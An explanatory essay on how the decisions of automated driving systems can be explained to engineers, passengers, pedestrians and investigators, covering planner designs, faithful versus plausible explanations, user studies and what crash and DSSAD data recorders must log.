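# Can an autonomous vehicle's decisions be explained to and by its designers?

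## What does it mean to explain an autonomous vehicle's decision?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving without a human driver. The best-known example is Waymo's robotaxis, which have driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An ADS chooses a path and a speed many times a second, and engineers, passengers, crash investigators and judges may all want to know afterwards why it made those choices. The research field that tries to answer them is called explainable AI. Its questions have become more pressing as trained neural networks take over choices that programmers used to write out as rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) traces the use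 of neural networks in driving back to 1988, when the ALVINN system followed a road using camera images and a laser range finder.

An invented case helps show what the question "why?" involves. A driverless car approaches a crosswalk that has no traffic light. A delivery van stopped at the kerb just before the crosswalk half hides a pedestrian waiting by the van's front corner. The car slows, and a passenger asks why.

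Several answers are true at once. The software detected a person beside the van. It predicted that she might step out. The planner, the part of the system that chooses the path and speed, compared several trajectories (planned sequences of positions and speeds over the next few seconds), and one that slowed down scored best. If the planner is a neural network, another answer is that engineers trained it months earlier on recordings in which human drivers slow down at places like this.

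These answers are compatible because they describe different points in one chain of causes. Which one is useful depends on who is asking. An engineer who suspects a faulty camera wants to hear about detection, while one who thinks the car is too timid wants to hear about the scoring. An explanation is an answer to a particular person's question about why the vehicle did one thing rather than another. Changing the alternative changes the question. For example, the pedestrian may explain why the car slowed instead of keeping its speed, but not why it slowed instead of stopping.

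### From sensors to brakes

The chain begins with perception software, which turns camera images and the returns from radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds. The pedestrian, for instance, may stay where she is or walk out at a normal pace. The planner uses these predictions, a map and a route to produce a trajectory, which the control software converts into steering, throttle and braking. Meanwhile, a localization component works out where the car is.

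Autoware, an open-source driving system, documents what passes between these stages. Its *Planning component design* specifies that the planner receives the detected objects, the state of each traffic light and an occupancy grid, which is a map of the ground that marks where objects are and which areas the sensors cannot reach. The planner then sends the control stage a trajectory that usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. An engineer who wants to know why the car slowed can in principle inspect all the data passed between stages. If perception mistook the pedestrian for part of the van, she will be missing from the object list, so the prediction stage will not forecast her movement and the planner will not plan to yield to her.

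### Three designs

In an explicit modular planner, programmers write the software's rules and the formulas it uses to compare options. Autoware works this way by default, with separate modules for lane changes, intersections, stop lines and crosswalks. Its crosswalk module estimates how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths meet, and plans a stop if the two times are close. Someone puzzled by a stop can find the condition in the code. Atakishiyev and colleagues consider modular systems easier to explain and debug for this reason, but they point out that errors pass from one component to the next and accumulate.

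A learned planner uses a trained neural network to choose what the vehicle does. Its decisions are clearer when more of the old pipeline remains around the network. Autoware's Diffusion Planner, a learned alternative to Autoware's rules, receives the map, the route, the tracked objects and the traffic light states, so an engineer can still check whether a pedestrian was among the tracked objects. But it has no written condition for giving way. This is the design's appeal, because the planner can learn to merge and give way from human driving data without anyone coding these behaviours by hand.

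End-to-end systems go further and map raw sensor data straight to a trajectory or control commands. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls them vision-action models. Such a system may not produce a list of objects that designers can check. Waymo argues that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid. The hybrid's components exchange embeddings, which are strings of numbers that the network has learned to use, but they also output objects and road features that other software can check. Waymo's point about missing intermediate results is valid, although the company is not a neutral judge. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), one of its vice presidents, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned of the risks in competitors' growing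 reliance on single end-to-end systems.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text and produces both text and a trajectory. At the crosswalk, it might write that a van partly hides a pedestrian and that the car should slow down, then produce a trajectory that slows the car. *ExploreVLA* (2026) describes how these models developed. Early ones such as DriveGPT-4 narrated the scene without driving. Later ones used language in planning, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 closely ties its written reasoning to the trajectory it predicts.

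What the text can explain depends on where the model produces it. In many of these models, as *BLUE* (2026) describes them, the description or reasoning comes before the control output, so the text can at least influence the action. A model can also produce the text and the trajectory separately from the same internal features, so that neither affects the other. Even when text does reach the planner, its influence may be limited. According to *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), when text is the only link between reasoning and planning, the fine detail of the trajectory depends on the reasoning only indirectly. Some models produce no text for some actions. The model in *STEER* (2026), for example, first selects whether to write out its reasoning or go directly to the trajectory. Intermediate reasoning can also take forms other than language. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues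 (2026) sorted 130 driving methods by the form of their intermediate state and found, besides language, visual and spatial forms, internal numerical states, and reasoning that takes place outside the model.

A safety layer may overrule the proposed trajectory, whichever design produced it. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a learned planner under a light set of rules. If the network chose to stop too close to a red light, the rules kept the car at a minimum distance. Autoware runs an independent validator after either of its planners. Autoware's developers have also written a stricter gate, which they describe as removing candidate trajectories that fail checks on vehicle limits, map boundaries, traffic lights and crosswalks, but Autoware 2.0.0 does not yet launch it. Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed trajectory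 against physical constraints and traffic law, but Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" too, so it is not simply a list of rules that an engineer could read.

Safety layers complicate the passenger's question. If the planner generated a plan to drive past the van at full speed and the safety layer blocked it, an account based on the planner alone would explain an action that the car never took.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

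A decision trace is a time-stamped record that links the inputs, the intermediate results, the options considered and the action taken. Autoware publishes part of such a trace in messages called planning factors, which record why each planning module stops, slows, shifts or turns the vehicle. A full trace holds far more than anyone could read, so somebody has to select from it before it can explain a decision.

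An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the action, and plausible if it convinces the person who hears it. Suppose the screen in the car reads "slowing for pedestrian", and the passenger looks up, sees a pedestrian and is satisfied. The explanation is plausible, but it may not be faithful, because the car could have slowed for another reason. Autoware's *Crosswalk* page for developers describes several features that can slow or stop the car, and only some depend on a pedestrian's predicted path. One lowers the speed when a large enough area near the crosswalk is hidden from the sensors, whether or not anyone is there. Another stops the car if vehicles parked before the crosswalk may block the view. Autoware's *Crosswalk* page for map makers describes a map tag that slows the car at a given crosswalk even when no one is near it. *Improved occlusion scenario coverage with a POMDP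 based behavior*, from the Technical University of Munich, presents a planner that places "phantom" pedestrians in risky hidden areas and plans around the chance that a real one will appear.

In each of these cases the car would have slowed even if the pedestrian had not been there. Its perception system may have missed her altogether. The message on the screen is then false, but the passenger cannot tell, because there really is a pedestrian by the van.

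The false account could lead an engineer to believe that detection worked. If the software missed the pedestrian because of her dark coat, and the car slowed only because of the hidden area behind the van, then it may not brake at all for the same woman at a crosswalk with a clear view. To find this out, the engineer needs a counterfactual test, which changes one input, keeps the rest fixed and checks whether the action changes. Here, the engineer would delete the pedestrian from the recorded scene and run the planner again. If the car slows exactly as before, her presence was not necessary for the slowdown.

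The test can fail when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk* describes a car waiting at a red light while a pedestrian stands on the crosswalk. At first both count as reasons for the stop. After a short time the display may show only the traffic light, and the car drives on when the light turns green. While both reasons are active, the car would still wait for the light if the pedestrian were removed, and it would presumably still wait for the pedestrian, at least for a few seconds, if the red light were removed. Removing them one at a time during those seconds would wrongly suggest that neither caused the stop.

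A false explanation can appear without anyone intending it. Autoware's *Planning factors* defines the labels that an application can show to passengers, and the label "crosswalk" means there are obstacles on the crosswalk. The default software maps each module to one label and leaves the field for further detail empty. If a slowdown for a hidden area is displayed at all, it would presumably carry the same label as a slowdown for a person.

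Written reasoning is more detailed than a label and therefore more persuasive. *AutoE2E* (2026) argues that a reasoning trace can be inspected in a way that a bare trajectory cannot, but that this helps only if someone shows that the trace corresponds to the action taken. According to the paper, research on VLA models mostly assumes this correspondence without checking it. The paper proposes a planner that uses no language, so this criticism favors its own approach. Even so, a VLA model that wrote "pedestrian ahead" at our crosswalk would need the same test as the label on the screen.

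People also make up plausible explanations. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars with partial automation, twelve of them Tesla drivers. One thought that crowded streets overloaded the system. Another believed that it needed a certain amount of traffic to keep going, and that North Dakota and Montana had too little. A third said that the car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it could not see the road beyond. Any of them may have been right, but they had no information with which to find out.

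### What stands in the way

The standard account of why people cannot check such theories comes from Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 distinguished three forms of opacity in algorithms. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on medical AI, describes all three. The first is secrecy, where developers keep the training data, code or other components inside the organisation. The second is a lack of technical literacy, where the person looking does not know enough to understand what they see. The third comes from the way learned systems work. Training adjusts a very large number of quantities at once, and the resulting computation does not break down into steps that match human reasoning.

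*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), a study of European vehicle approval, adds a fourth form, the opacity of behaviour that emerges from interaction with an open physical environment. Autoware's crosswalk module provides an example. If a person stands near the crosswalk with no intention of walking, the car yields and keeps yielding while the person stays there. An engineer can easily read the yielding rule but could not learn from it how often this deadlock occurs on real streets. Autoware's developers dealt with the deadlock by adding a timer that cancels the yield.

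*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so we can ask what makes a system opaque to a particular person. Secrecy hinders outsiders, and the paper calls this kind of opacity "shallow" because the party in power could choose to end it. Lack of technical literacy also mainly affects passengers, judges and officials. But both problems can affect people inside the company too. A carmaker that buys a sealed perception unit from a supplier is an outsider to that unit, and a brake engineer may understand a neural network no better than a passenger does.

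The opacity of learned systems hinders even their designers. They have access to every number in the network, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that even people competent to understand a model may be unable to examine all of it because it has too many weights and connections. Explicit planners only partly avoid this problem, since the list of objects their readable rules operate on usually comes from a trained network. Behaviour that emerges on the road also hinders designers, whichever of the three designs they have chosen.

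Burrell separated the forms of opacity because they need different remedies, a reason that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes up. A court can order a company to hand over its files, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of training, but neither measure by itself reveals why a network slowed the car. That gives companies a motive to describe one kind of opacity as another. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that technical opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, and that claims of it should not be taken at face value. A manufacturer may be right that nobody can know why its network braked the car, yet still have a log that shows whether the software detected a pedestrian.

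## How does an explanation for designers differ from one for passengers?

An engineer and a passenger can need very different explanations of the same stop. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who may want an explanation into three classes: passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other end users; developers and repair technicians; and regulators, auditors, crash investigators and insurers. According to the survey, lay people may be content with an explanation that requires little background knowledge, whereas developers prefer fine detail in technical terms.

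Explanations for designers and passengers differ in purpose as well as vocabulary. A passenger uses an explanation to decide whether to relax, while an engineer uses one to decide what to change in the software. An explanation can therefore succeed for a passenger by calming them, even if it doesn't show the engineer what went wrong.

### One event, five questions

The example of the crosswalk with the delivery van can work for all five audiences if we add a collision. Suppose the software at first fails to detect the pedestrian in her dark coat, but slows the car from 40 to 25 km/h anyway because the van hides part of the pavement. She steps off the kerb 2.6 seconds after the slowdown begins. The software detects her half a second later, the planner brakes hard and the car stops just short of her. A scooter rider close behind cannot stop in time and hits the bumper. All the answers in the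 table come from this one invented record.

| Who asks | Question | Time available | Use of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why did the software detect her so late? | Days | To find the fault and repair it | Until 3.1 s the detector gave the shape beside the van a score of 0.31 for "person", and it lists a person only from 0.5. The hidden-area rule caused the first slowdown, and she played no part in it. |
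| Safety driver | Do I have to brake? | Under a second | To take over or leave the car alone | "View blocked" at 0.0 s, then "person, braking" at 3.2 s |
| Crash investigator | What did the software detect, when, and what did the car do next? | Weeks or months | To establish causes and responsibility | Slowdown at 0.0 s, pedestrian off the kerb at 2.6 s, first detection at 3.1 s, hard braking at 3.2 s, standstill at 4.4 s, impact from behind at 4.9 s |
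| Passenger | Why did we stop so hard, and am I safe? | A few seconds | To relax, complain or call for help | "The car slowed because a van blocked the view. It detected a pedestrian late and braked hard." |
| Pedestrian | Will it stop for me? | Before she steps out | To cross or wait | No signal until 3.2 s, when a light on the car shows that it is giving way |

The pedestrian needs her answer before 2.6 seconds, when the software has not yet detected her. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is physically dangerous for her. If the light came on at every slowdown near a crosswalk, she would think the car was yielding to her, so she might walk out.

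A safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test vehicle ready to take over, has almost as little time as a passenger to take in an explanation. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) point out in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* that what such a person needs to know depends on the level of automation. A car that may hand back control has to keep its driver informed for safety, while explanations in a car that handles every situation alone mainly serve trust and comfort. Over many drives, a safety driver can also learn how the planner tends to behave, which researchers have studied in road tests of CW-Net, a learned planner that reports familiar concepts.

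The engineer and the investigator start from the same record. The engineer can brighten the coat in the recorded images, change the threshold and rerun the detector, whereas the investigator has to establish what happened on one occasion, for people who may dispute it. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) illustrates the investigator's task with a case from the International Telecommunication Union, in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and there are no eyewitnesses. The evidence would have to come from what the car's software observed and which rules and signs it acted on. Omeiza therefore wants explanations for investigators to be comprehensive and faithful, and those for passengers to be simpler and less detailed.

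The University of York draws a similar distinction for the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving test car failed to recognise as a pedestrian. The person at the wheel would have needed an explanation before the impact, along with a request to take over. Afterwards, the developers needed one for debugging, and the regulators needed one for their investigation.

### Causal, contrastive and counterfactual

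Explanations also differ in the question they answer, and Omeiza and colleagues list four such questions in their survey. The answer to "What are you doing?" is a description, such as "slowing down", which gives no cause. The answer to "Why did you do X?" is a factual explanation, which does give a cause, such as that the car slowed because the van hid part of the pavement.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why did you not do Y?" For a passenger who expected the car to stop at the crosswalk straight away, the explanation would be that the software had not detected anyone.

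The question "What would you do if Z?" calls for a counterfactual explanation, for example that the car would have continued at 40 km/h if the van had not been there. Because that drive never took place, an engineer needs to run a counterfactual test before making the claim.

Contrastive explanations did best in one of the Oxford group's own experiments, which Omeiza and Kunze report in *Explainability*, a page of practical guidance. Each group of participants received one of the four kinds of explanation. Only the contrastive group made more positive comments about trust after the experience than before it. This group also scored highest on a quiz about the driving events, except those involving a near-miss. Omeiza gives the number of participants as 101, so each group was fairly small.

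A contrastive explanation is hard to produce outside an experiment because it depends on knowing what the listener expected. An engineer can specify the alternative trajectory exactly, but the software in a taxi has to infer whether the passenger expected a stop, a swerve or no reaction. That may be one reason contrastive explanations were rare in the driving research that the 2021 survey covered.

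Engineers also ask questions that span many events, such as whether the detector generally misses people in dark coats. Answering that requires thousands of recordings, and an explanation of a single stop can only give engineers a reason to investigate.

### What to tell people, when and how

Human drivers' explanations are one model for the content of a message. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) studied recordings of a driver who explained each manoeuvre aloud. The driver usually began by naming the type of road user, its position and what it was doing. The driver then stated the plan, sometimes with the traffic rule behind it.

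In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested how much of this a driver can use. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford. They drove normally, but the car braked by itself in emergencies. About a second before it braked, one group heard a "how" message ("Car is braking"), another heard a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third heard both in one sentence. The rest heard no message.

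Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times, the fewest of any group, but they also felt the least positive about the drive. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only the action made drivers passive, as if the car were in full control, and that hearing both was too much to process at once.

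In this experiment, which is often cited as evidence for telling drivers why a car acts, the reason helped only when the message also described the action. The reason alone made no difference to how often drivers left the road, compared with silence. Leaving the road was also the only one of six driving measures that the messages significantly affected. It matters more here that drivers liked the safest message least, because users choosing by preference would have picked a less safe one.

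Passengers don't have to steer, and they may need fewer reasons for what the vehicle does. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, took participants out in real vehicles and used mixed reality to overlay what the vehicle perceived, what it attended to, or both. The perception display improved ratings of trust, safety and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even though it did not explain why the vehicle acted. Such a display is also easier to keep faithful, because it can show the same object list that the planner receives and makes no claim about causes. At our crosswalk, it would have shown empty pavement where the passenger could see a woman standing, which would rightly alarm the passenger.

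Most studies of timing favour explaining before the car acts. People also want explanations more in some situations than in others. Participants in *To Explain or Not to Explain* agreed more about the need for one in near-crashes and emergencies than in ordinary driving. Kim's group found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show passengers information, so that they don't get too much. *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a later project from the same laboratory, recorded when passengers on real roads wanted an explanation, with a hidden human driver simulating the automation. The best predictors were data on the vehicle's motion and the passenger's bodily signals. Engineers are interested in different moments. If the software misses a pedestrian but the ride stays smooth, the passenger has nothing to ask about, but the recording may be the most important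 one the engineers get that week.

The best medium depends on what the person is doing. Speech can reach a passenger who is looking at a phone, while a display suits one who is watching the road. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network, are common in research, but Omeiza considers them hard for passengers to understand. Engineers have time to study logs, replays and plots.

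*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of timing, and it also covers whether the car should speak at all. The study put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car. In one condition, a voice announced every event as it began. In the other, it spoke immediately only for an approaching emergency vehicle, delayed two other messages by 20 seconds, and stayed silent about a mild slowdown, a work zone and a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. On a seven-point scale, the selective voice reduced the feeling of interruption from 3.71 to 2.14, but usefulness also fell from 4.51 to 3.71. Average trust was about 4.95 in both conditions.

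At the pedestrian crossing, where participants were watching the road, silence lowered ratings of interruption from 3.68 to 1.49 and of usefulness from 4.71 to 2.39. Trust also fell, from 5.29 to 4.63, but the difference was not significant. Some people welcomed the quiet because they could see the pedestrian, while one objected that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." Although the average was unchanged, people who had trusted automated vehicles before the experiment judged the selective voice much more favourably than those who had not.

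The objector wanted the voice to provide evidence that the car had detected the pedestrian, as an engineer would want from a log. It could not, because the researchers had recorded the messages beforehand and scripted the pedestrian, so the recording would have played whether or not any software had detected her. That was a reasonable way to study timing, but a real car could mislead its passengers in the same way.

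### What a wrong explanation does to trust

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when passengers notice an error in an explanation. Online, 232 people watched videos of a simulated car that drove correctly throughout. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions, which differed only in the explanation. For example, if the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation gave both the action and the reason. Another gave the right action but a cyclist as the reason. The third got both wrong and described the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

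Satisfaction with the explanation fell from 6.38 out of 10 to 3.13 when it gave the wrong reason, and to 2.20 when it also gave the wrong action. Comfort in relying on the car fell from 4.59 to 3.48 and then 2.71. The share of ratings in which people would rather rely on the car than take control fell from about 37% to 24% and then 16%. Confidence in the car's driving ability fell from 5.16 to 3.68 and then 2.84, although the driving was identical. When the announced action would have caused a crash, satisfaction and confidence fell by almost another half point.

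Kaufman and colleagues call the viewers' loss of confidence in the driving surprising, but it seems fairly sensible to me. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misclassified the pedestrian, and a viewer cannot tell whether the detector or the message is wrong.

 

The experiment probably overstates the effect of a single mistake. Participants saw all three versions of the same scene, which made the errors easy to spot, and their average age was under 24. Anyone could also see the errors by looking through the windscreen. Kaufman's group cites earlier research from other fields showing that people without expertise tend to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. The false "slowing for pedestrian" message at the crosswalk would go unnoticed in the same way. Passengers give lower ratings for errors they can see, so a company that cares about ratings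 has a reason to prefer messages that nobody can prove wrong.

Vague wording is one way to write such messages. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, gave 39 people two simulated rides each. On one ride, the voice called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle", which was vague enough to hide any perception error. On the other, it used precise names, and one of its 22 explanations was wrong because the software had misclassified a car as a van.

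Passengers felt about equally safe on both rides (averaging 4.89 and 4.93 out of 7) and about equally anxious. But they wanted to take over the driving more when the explanations were precise (3.31 against 2.79). Omeiza and colleagues suggest that the detail allowed people to judge the car's decisions and disagree with some of them. The experiment had no ride without explanations, so it cannot show that either kind made people feel safer than none.

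A designer who wanted only to keep passengers comfortable would choose the vague voice. The car drove correctly on both rides, so passengers' stronger wish to take over when they heard the detailed voice was not a response to danger. In a car with a serious fault, however, the same detail could prompt a passenger to press the stop button or report the problem.

### Can a simple explanation be faithful?

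An explanation for passengers has to serve two different aims, comfort and well-placed trust. *TimelyTale* argues that explanations should match trust to what the vehicle can do, which sometimes means lowering it. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), well-designed explanations did help drivers assess the vehicle's behaviour accurately in unexpected situations, and trust rose as well. The two aims conflict when the vehicle has done badly. Telling our passenger that the car detected the pedestrian late will rightly make the rest of the ride less comfortable.

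Engineers face no such conflict, because for them an explanation that exposes a fault is a success. The usual evaluation methods reflect this difference. Omeiza and Kunze note that researchers check faithfulness with quantitative tests, such as changing the inputs and observing the behaviour, and check usefulness mostly with user studies. Research on autonomous driving has relied mainly on user studies, which can show that people understood and liked a message, but not that it accurately described the software. In several of the experiments described here, researchers wrote the messages in advance, so there was no planner whose reasons the messages could report.

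A short explanation can still be faithful. "Slowing, view blocked" leaves out the speeds, the threshold and the detector's score, but it agrees with the record, whereas "Slowing for pedestrian" is just as short but false. Coarse wording can also be accurate. "Road user" remains true if the software has misclassified a pedestrian as a cyclist, and the error may not matter to a passenger if the car would brake the same way for both. It does matter to an engineer, so the log has to keep the exact label even when the spoken explanation leaves it out.

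A true explanation can still mislead by omission. "Braked for a pedestrian" is true of the hard stop at 3.2 seconds, but it suggests that everything went as it should. The passenger asked why the car stopped so hard, and the answer is that the software detected the pedestrian late. If it had detected her earlier, the car could have stopped gently. A summary can safely omit most causes, but not the one that explains why the event differed from what the listener had reason to expect.

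Simplification fails more seriously when a message draws on something other than the vehicle's own processing. In the experiment on vague and precise wording, for example, the explainer predicted the car's action with a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no conditions, and turned the most important conditions into a sentence. If the prediction was wrong, the explainer instead applied fixed rules to the simulator's perfect knowledge of the scene. The resulting sentence about the road was sensible, but it need not have matched anything the car had used. Even when the prediction was correct, the tree and the car may have arrived at the same action for different reasons.

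Training data can cause the same problem. According to the 2021 survey, most public driving datasets contain video of the surroundings but no record of the vehicle's internal state. An explainer trained on them can learn what a person would say about a scene, but not why a particular planner acted as it did.

A better arrangement is to derive every explanation from one trace. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes a continuous history of actions and explanations that could be used for post-trip analysis and forensic investigation, while passengers hear only a selection. One way to organise such a record is Omeiza and Kunze's tree, which links actions to observations and road rules and gives different types of explanation depending on the path followed. In our example, the path from the slowdown leads to the hidden area,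 which answers "why did the vehicle slow down?" The branch for a full stop requires a detected pedestrian, and none was detected, which answers "why did it not stop?"

To support both explanations, the trace must record the cause of each action as well as the action. If it recorded a lower speed but not the rule that lowered it, the engineer's explanation and the software-generated message to the passenger would both be guesses. Storing the message with the data behind it also helps, because an engineer could then search for every ride on which the screen mentioned a pedestrian who was not in the object list.

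A learned planner may have no single rule to record, so a designer could display "pedestrian detected, slowing", which claims less than "slowing because of pedestrian". The designer can check both parts of the first message against the log without knowing how the network connects them. Most passengers will still assume that the car is slowing because of the pedestrian.

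## What must a vehicle record for a decision to be traced?

An engineer can check the message "pedestrian detected, slowing" against a log only if the log contains the detection, the slowdown and the time of each. But the engineer cannot tell from those entries why the car slowed to 25 km/h instead of stopping, or whether the previous version of the software would have done better. Nobody knows during the drive which of these questions will come up, so the vehicle has to record more than is needed to answer any one of them.

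The table lists the contents of a sufficient trace, with examples from the invented collision at the crosswalk.

| Item | Example from the crosswalk | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data on a common clock | Camera images of a dark coat beside the van | Could the software have detected her sooner? |
| Detected objects with confidence | A score of 0.31 for "person" until 3.1 s | Did the detector miss her completely, or almost find her? |
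| Predictions | A forecast from 3.1 s that she will keep walking | Did the planner brake for where she was, or for where she was likely to be? |
| Candidate trajectories with scores | A gentler stop that scored worse than hard braking | Did the planner consider a better option, and why did it lose? |
| Rule checks | The hidden-area rule, active from 0.0 s | Which rule caused the first slowdown? |
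| Safety overrides | None | Did the car follow the planner or the safety layer? |
| Remote instructions | None | Did a person outside the car influence the decision? |
| Versions of software, model weights and map | An identifier for each | Which program and which map should engineers examine? |

The vehicle must also record its commands to the brakes and steering, and how it then moved, because a worn brake can make a good decision look like a bad one.

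The common clock matters because the order of events helps engineers work out what caused what. In the example, hard braking begins a tenth of a second after the detection. If the detector's clock ran two tenths of a second ahead of the brake controller's, the braking would appear to come first, and an engineer would look for a cause other than the pedestrian.

Confidence scores are most useful for objects that the software rejected. A log of only the finished object list would show nothing beside the van whether the score was 0.31 or zero, since both are below the detector's threshold. But the two scores call for different repairs. A score of 0.31 suggests that the threshold is too high or that the training data contained too few dark coats, while a score of zero could mean that something blocked the lens.

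The record should also include the trajectories that the planner rejected. Answering a contrastive question, such as why the car did not swerve, requires knowing whether the planner rejected that option or never generated it, and only a record of the options can show which. Some learned planners produce a single trajectory, so they have no rejected candidates to record.

Remote instructions are easy to overlook because the car still does the driving. A British paper from October 2026, as summarised by the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, describes remote assistance as information supplied while the ADS continues to drive. Suppose a remote assistant had told our car that the van was parked and that the car could go round it. If the trace omitted that message, an engineer would search the planner for the cause of a manoeuvre that a person had suggested. Consumer Reports (2026) asked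 the American road safety regulator to make companies state in incident reports whether they had used remote assistance or remote operation.

If nobody sent an instruction, the software has to write "none" in the table, because a blank field could also mean that the recorder had failed.

Version identifiers take up almost no space, but they are useless unless the developer also archives the files they refer to. By the time an investigator asks for the files, the fleet may have received several updates and the map may have changed. If the car slowed at a crosswalk because of a map tag that someone has since deleted, an investigator looking at the current map will see no reason for the slowdown.

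### Four kinds of recorder

Ordinary cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a short record of a crash. Chen and Hynd (2025) report in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of advice to the British government, that it typically does so only when the impact is severe enough to deploy the airbags, and that hitting a pedestrian or a cyclist may not be enough. An EDR would probably not record the scooter running into our car's bumper.

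UN Regulation No. 160 (EUR-Lex), which governs EDRs in cars and vans, also leaves out the location, date and time of the event. This helps protect privacy, but it prevents investigators from matching the required data to other logs by time. The sampling rate also limits how much detail the recorder captures. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026, negotiators revising the EDR rules chose ten samples a second over two, despite industry objections about the burden. At two a second, the hard stop in our example would have left two or three data points.

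The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records the state and performance of the ADS. Early versions established little more than who was driving. Japan's standard, MLIT's *作動状態記録装置の技術基準* (2023), requires a record of when the system changed mode, issued a takeover request or began a manoeuvre to minimise risk, and when a person overrode it. International negotiators agreed on a wider purpose, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022). The recorder would serve mainly to monitor safety performance and identify when the ADS was in control, with liability as a possible further use.

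In the newer design that Chen and Hynd describe, the recorder continually logs time-stamped flags, for example when the ADS starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe fault. A triggering event such as a collision also starts a more detailed recording that lists values moment by moment. A regulator can use this recording to reconstruct what happened and compare the system's response with the expected one.

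The developer's own logs can hold everything in the table, because the developer decides what goes into them. Autoware, for instance, runs on ROS 2, a software framework in which modules exchange messages that an engineer can save to a file and play back. Engineers use such logs to find faults. The weakness of these logs is that the developer decides what to record, how long to keep it and, unless the law requires otherwise, who may read it.

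Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a fourth kind of recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal state data. Investigators could use it to discover how and why a machine caused an accident. The aim of finding out why distinguishes the proposal from the DSSAD, which negotiators designed around performance and control. An ethical black box would record similar data to a good developer's log, but it would be for people outside the company.

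### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to suit different national approval systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that both require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) gives the parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

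The recorder provisions are in Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of the Global Technical Regulation. Negotiators transferred them from a guidance text, which GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises. The recorder must log time-stamped events, including when an automated driving feature is activated or deactivated, when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it makes a fallback response. During a triggering event such as a collision, the recorder must also store a time series that includes the vehicle's motion and sensor data.

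Camera images were one of the last points to be settled. An amendment of June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes them mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. Regulation 185 has the same interval. In our example the scooter hits the car at 4.9 seconds, so the images would begin 2.1 seconds before the first slowdown. An investigator could see the pedestrian waiting beside the van and compare the moment she becomes visible with the moment the software first listed her.

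That comparison depends on what counts as a "detected object", which negotiators worked on for about a year. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists German comments from March 2025 on recording objects, and separate proposals from the European Commission later that month on object data and on end-to-end systems. In February 2026 the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly proposed amendments on "detected objects" and on the precision of the data. The working group on recorders approved definitions at its session that month.

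The wording matters for two reasons. First, if an object counts as detected only once it passes the software's own threshold, the record will omit the score of 0.31, and a near-detection will look the same as a complete miss. Second, if an end-to-end system has no object list, a rule that demands one could lead the manufacturer to add a component that generates it just for the recorder. The list might describe the road accurately but have had no influence on the car's action.

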